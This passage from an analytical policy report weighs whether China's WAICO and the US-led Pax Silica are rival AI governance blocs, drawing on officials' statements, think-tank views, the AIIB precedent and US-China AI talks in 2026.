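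Buyers also want to know that their access will last. Capelouto reports that in June 2026 the United States abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, disrupting the work of foreign companies and governments. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize, participants said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. Several also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. Bean lists other complaints, including that Pax Silica is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico, but he considers it the best-placed effort of its kind.

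### What American officials said about WAICO

In July 2026, a State Department spokesperson criticized China's AI diplomacy, telling Capelouto that China begins with "promises of partnership" and ends with countries depending on its infrastructure and following its "substandard" technical standards. The spokesperson was addressing Chinese policy as a whole and did not cite a WAICO standard, since none yet existed.

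In a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in August, an unnamed American official described WAICO as a Chinese initiative "to advance a competing vision for AI". The official doubted that a country could join it and remain a trusted American partner.

Reuters had also seen a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the June statement on AI. The letter tells them to "choose deliberately" and says they cannot combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China or WAICO. The official summarized the message as "you can't have it both ways". The department refused to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change.

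If Washington sent the letter and enforced it, that would be strong evidence of rivalry, because a country would have to leave one group to stay in the other. The pressure would come from the American side, as China's public invitation to join WAICO contains no demand to leave Pax Silica. Kazakhstan would be the obvious test. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explained in October that the country wants both powers' technology and a say in the rules.

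The draft treats the two memberships as incompatible, although neither requires much yet. Specific projects could still cause conflict. If a member helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, for example, Washington would have a reason to exclude it from cooperation on export controls. Attending a seminar in Shanghai on crop monitoring would be a much weaker reason.

Even some supporters of Pax Silica dislike the idea of forcing countries to choose. The political analyst Ian Bremmer calls the initiative good and overdue, but notes that many governments already worry about depending on the United States and cannot be sure that Trump's policies will last (GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026)). According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026), the China analyst Rui Ma argued that the letter could do Washington more harm than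 good because it would invite people to contrast American pressure with China's promise of open technology.

China's embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would hold back AI and serve nobody's interests. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai, similarly wrote in People's Daily Online that WAICO rejects "zero-sum games". He gave the example of Kenyan farmers who use crop-monitoring systems developed with Chinese teams. He wrote four days after the signing, so this work must have started without WAICO. The example supports his claim that Chinese cooperation can be useful, but it cannot show how WAICO will operate.

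### Washington's objection to UN-led governance

American officials rejected UN leadership on AI before WAICO existed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that several international bodies, including the UN, had promoted burdensome rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

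In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel. An American diplomat said the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The United States still took part in the Geneva Dialogue in July, but sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, who emphasized AI adoption, economic growth and individual liberty.

The United States was more supportive of UN-led AI governance in 2024. That year the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on capacity building, both without a vote and each with the other country's support. The United States now opposes both UN-led governance and WAICO. China supports the UN's AI bodies, at least in its votes and speeches, while building an organization outside them. It is therefore misleading to describe WAICO as a challenge to a Western group that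 supports the UN.

### The EU, Britain and Japan

The EU has joined the American effort while still supporting work at the UN. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to secure supply chains, help European companies and strengthen the EU's "tech sovereignty". The announcement, issued three weeks before the WAICO signing, does not mention the proposed organization. A few days later in Geneva, Commission official Roberto Viola called for credible, independent science at the UN and warned against a race to the bottom.

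This combination is hard to reduce to a choice between Washington and Beijing. European countries voted for the UN Panel that the United States opposed, and the EU's binding AI rules differ from the light regulation favoured in the June statement. The EU can cooperate with Washington on chips while disagreeing about how to govern the models that run on them. A European official could therefore accept Caster's criticism of WAICO and still object to parts of the American alternative.

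Britain's position is also easier to judge from what it has joined. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, coordinates the international network of safety institutes and signed the San Francisco Declaration. It has not signed WAICO's agreement, but members of a British delegation attended the closed meeting on AI testing in Shanghai that July, so staying outside WAICO did not prevent technical contact with China. None of these steps is an official British position on WAICO.

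Japan describes its participation in Pax Silica as cooperation among "like-minded countries" to strengthen AI supply chains. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) also emphasizes economic security and does not comment on China's WAICO proposal. Japan has backed both the Hiroshima AI Process and Pax Silica from the start, so WAICO would have to offer something quite different to attract it.

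### Doubts about WAICO's influence

The most sceptical observers question whether WAICO does enough to rival anyone. The experts who saw more optics than commitments in July said much the same of Pax Silica, and worried that the two initiatives would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. That could happen even if neither achieved much, because governments and companies might start to avoid projects that looked like taking a side.

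Veronika Blablová of CEIAS calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for AI work that China already does with individual countries. That description would explain why Xi could announce training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system before WAICO had a budget. It would also limit WAICO's effect, because grouping existing projects under a new name does not create new ones. Still, she thinks it could help China find more partners, gain regular support for its positions at the UN and open markets for its AI.

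Blablová adds that American policy may make China look like the steadier partner. If so, Washington's sudden changes to export rules could help WAICO more than Chinese speeches do.

Others think that cheap open-weight models will have more influence than rules. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). The Next Web reports that, according to Hugging Face's chief executive, Chinese models account for 41 percent of open-model downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure because a student's download counts the same as a ministry's, and one download can serve thousands of users or none.

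Chatham House gives more weight to the combination of China's AI models and institutions. It argues that China's attempt to lead on governance would gain little support without popular AI models, and that their spread now helps China draft rules through WAICO. On this view, governments come to Shanghai because of the models, and China can use WAICO to turn their interest into agreements. Chatham House also cites a Chinese official as saying that Beijing plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly.

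Vaknin describes Pax Silica and WAICO as two ways to build coalitions, with the United States relying on control over important technologies and China on cheap models, training and institutions. Although WAICO has done little so far, he advises Israel to monitor WAICO's standards and partnerships rather than join, because membership could cause friction with Washington.

However, cheap models may not give China lasting economic power. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in CEIAS's collection that nobody can keep charging a premium for a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers compete so fiercely that even technical breakthroughs bring them little profit. WAICO could help them sell related services abroad but could not solve this problem by itself.

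### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a precedent

Governments had a similar argument over the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China proposed in 2013 and the United States urged its allies not to join. In March 2015, Treasury Secretary Jack Lew questioned whether the bank would meet existing standards on workers' rights, the environment and corruption. When Britain and other allies joined anyway, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers wrote that people might remember that month as the moment the United States lost its role as underwriter of the global economic system.

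The AIIB's early work looked much less like a takeover. In April 2016, three months after it opened, it signed an agreement to co-finance projects with the World Bank, which would prepare and supervise them under its own rules on procurement, the environment and social protection. That June, the AIIB approved its first four projects, worth $509 million in total. It co-financed three, including an Indonesian slum-upgrading project with the World Bank, and financed a Bangladeshi power project alone.

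The World Bank also continued to grow, and in 2018 its shareholders, including the United States and China, agreed to add $13 billion to its capital. Co-financing projects with the World Bank let the AIIB learn from an experienced lender and gave borrowers more money for those projects. The two banks are a good example of institutions that have the same task and complement each other.

Worries about Chinese control persisted. China holds about a quarter of the AIIB's votes, enough to block major decisions that require a three-quarters majority. In 2023 Canada suspended its activity at the bank after a Canadian executive resigned and accused the Communist Party of dominating it, which the bank denied. But the AIIB does not simply follow Chinese foreign policy. It put its business in Russia and Belarus on hold in March 2022, although Beijing opposed Western sanctions.

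This history is a good reason to distrust early predictions that WAICO will displace existing bodies, but a weaker reason to expect WAICO to cooperate with them. Two banks can cooperate by dividing the cost of a road and following one set of safeguards, but sharing costs would not resolve a disagreement between two bodies about whether a government may use AI to track protesters.

The AIIB also had European members that could press for familiar lending standards from inside, while no OECD country has signed WAICO's agreement. The AIIB started with $100 billion in authorized capital and had an obvious partner in the World Bank. WAICO has no public budget, and the Global Fund for AI, its most natural financial partner at the UN, was still under preparation in July 2026. Vaknin notes that when Israel joined the AIIB in 2015, competition between the great powers was less intense than it is now,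 and infrastructure finance was less central to it than AI is today.

WAICO's closest equivalent to the AIIB's agreement with the World Bank would be a training programme funded jointly with a UN agency and run under that agency's rules. A course can have a shared budget and syllabus, unlike a dispute over surveillance. The AIIB reached its first agreement of this kind within months of opening, so it would not take outsiders a decade to see whether WAICO was trying to reach one.

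### Direct talks between the United States and China

Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI despite their governments' competing initiatives. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) described plans for a safety protocol and reported the argument that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. That lead may be small, as a Commerce Department analysis cited by Axios put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

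American politicians had reservations about the talks. Democratic senator Chris Coons opposed giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Republican senator Jim Banks warned officials that AI was especially difficult to negotiate. A government that wants to limit a competitor's computing power may hesitate to share details of its own safety tests, and the competitor may suspect that any safety rule is another way to hold it back.

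Many people Graylin met in Shanghai wanted to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. He thinks talks are more likely to succeed if they focus on criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than if they start with loss of control over AI. He also thinks the US government lacks the people to carry out a technical agreement and the political support to sustain one.

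In late September 2026 the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, and the Chinese foreign ministry publicly defended the dialogue. In the same week, according to Joris de Mooij of NYU, the White House science adviser warned the Security Council against any drift toward global governance, repeating the position Kratsios had set out there a year earlier. Washington therefore objected to UN leadership but not to every form of cooperation with Beijing. The agreement came about six weeks after Reuters revealed the draft letter that would make other governments choose between the two powers' initiatives. Smaller countries could reasonably ask why they should avoid a Chinese organization while Washington itself negotiates with China.

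An American official could answer that talking to a competitor is different from joining its organization. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over naval incidents without joining each other's alliances. The dialogue therefore doesn't prove that WAICO and Pax Silica are compatible, but it shows that the two powers can share some safety work while competing for partners and sales. If the talks produced a common form for reporting AI incidents, for example, countries in either group could use it.
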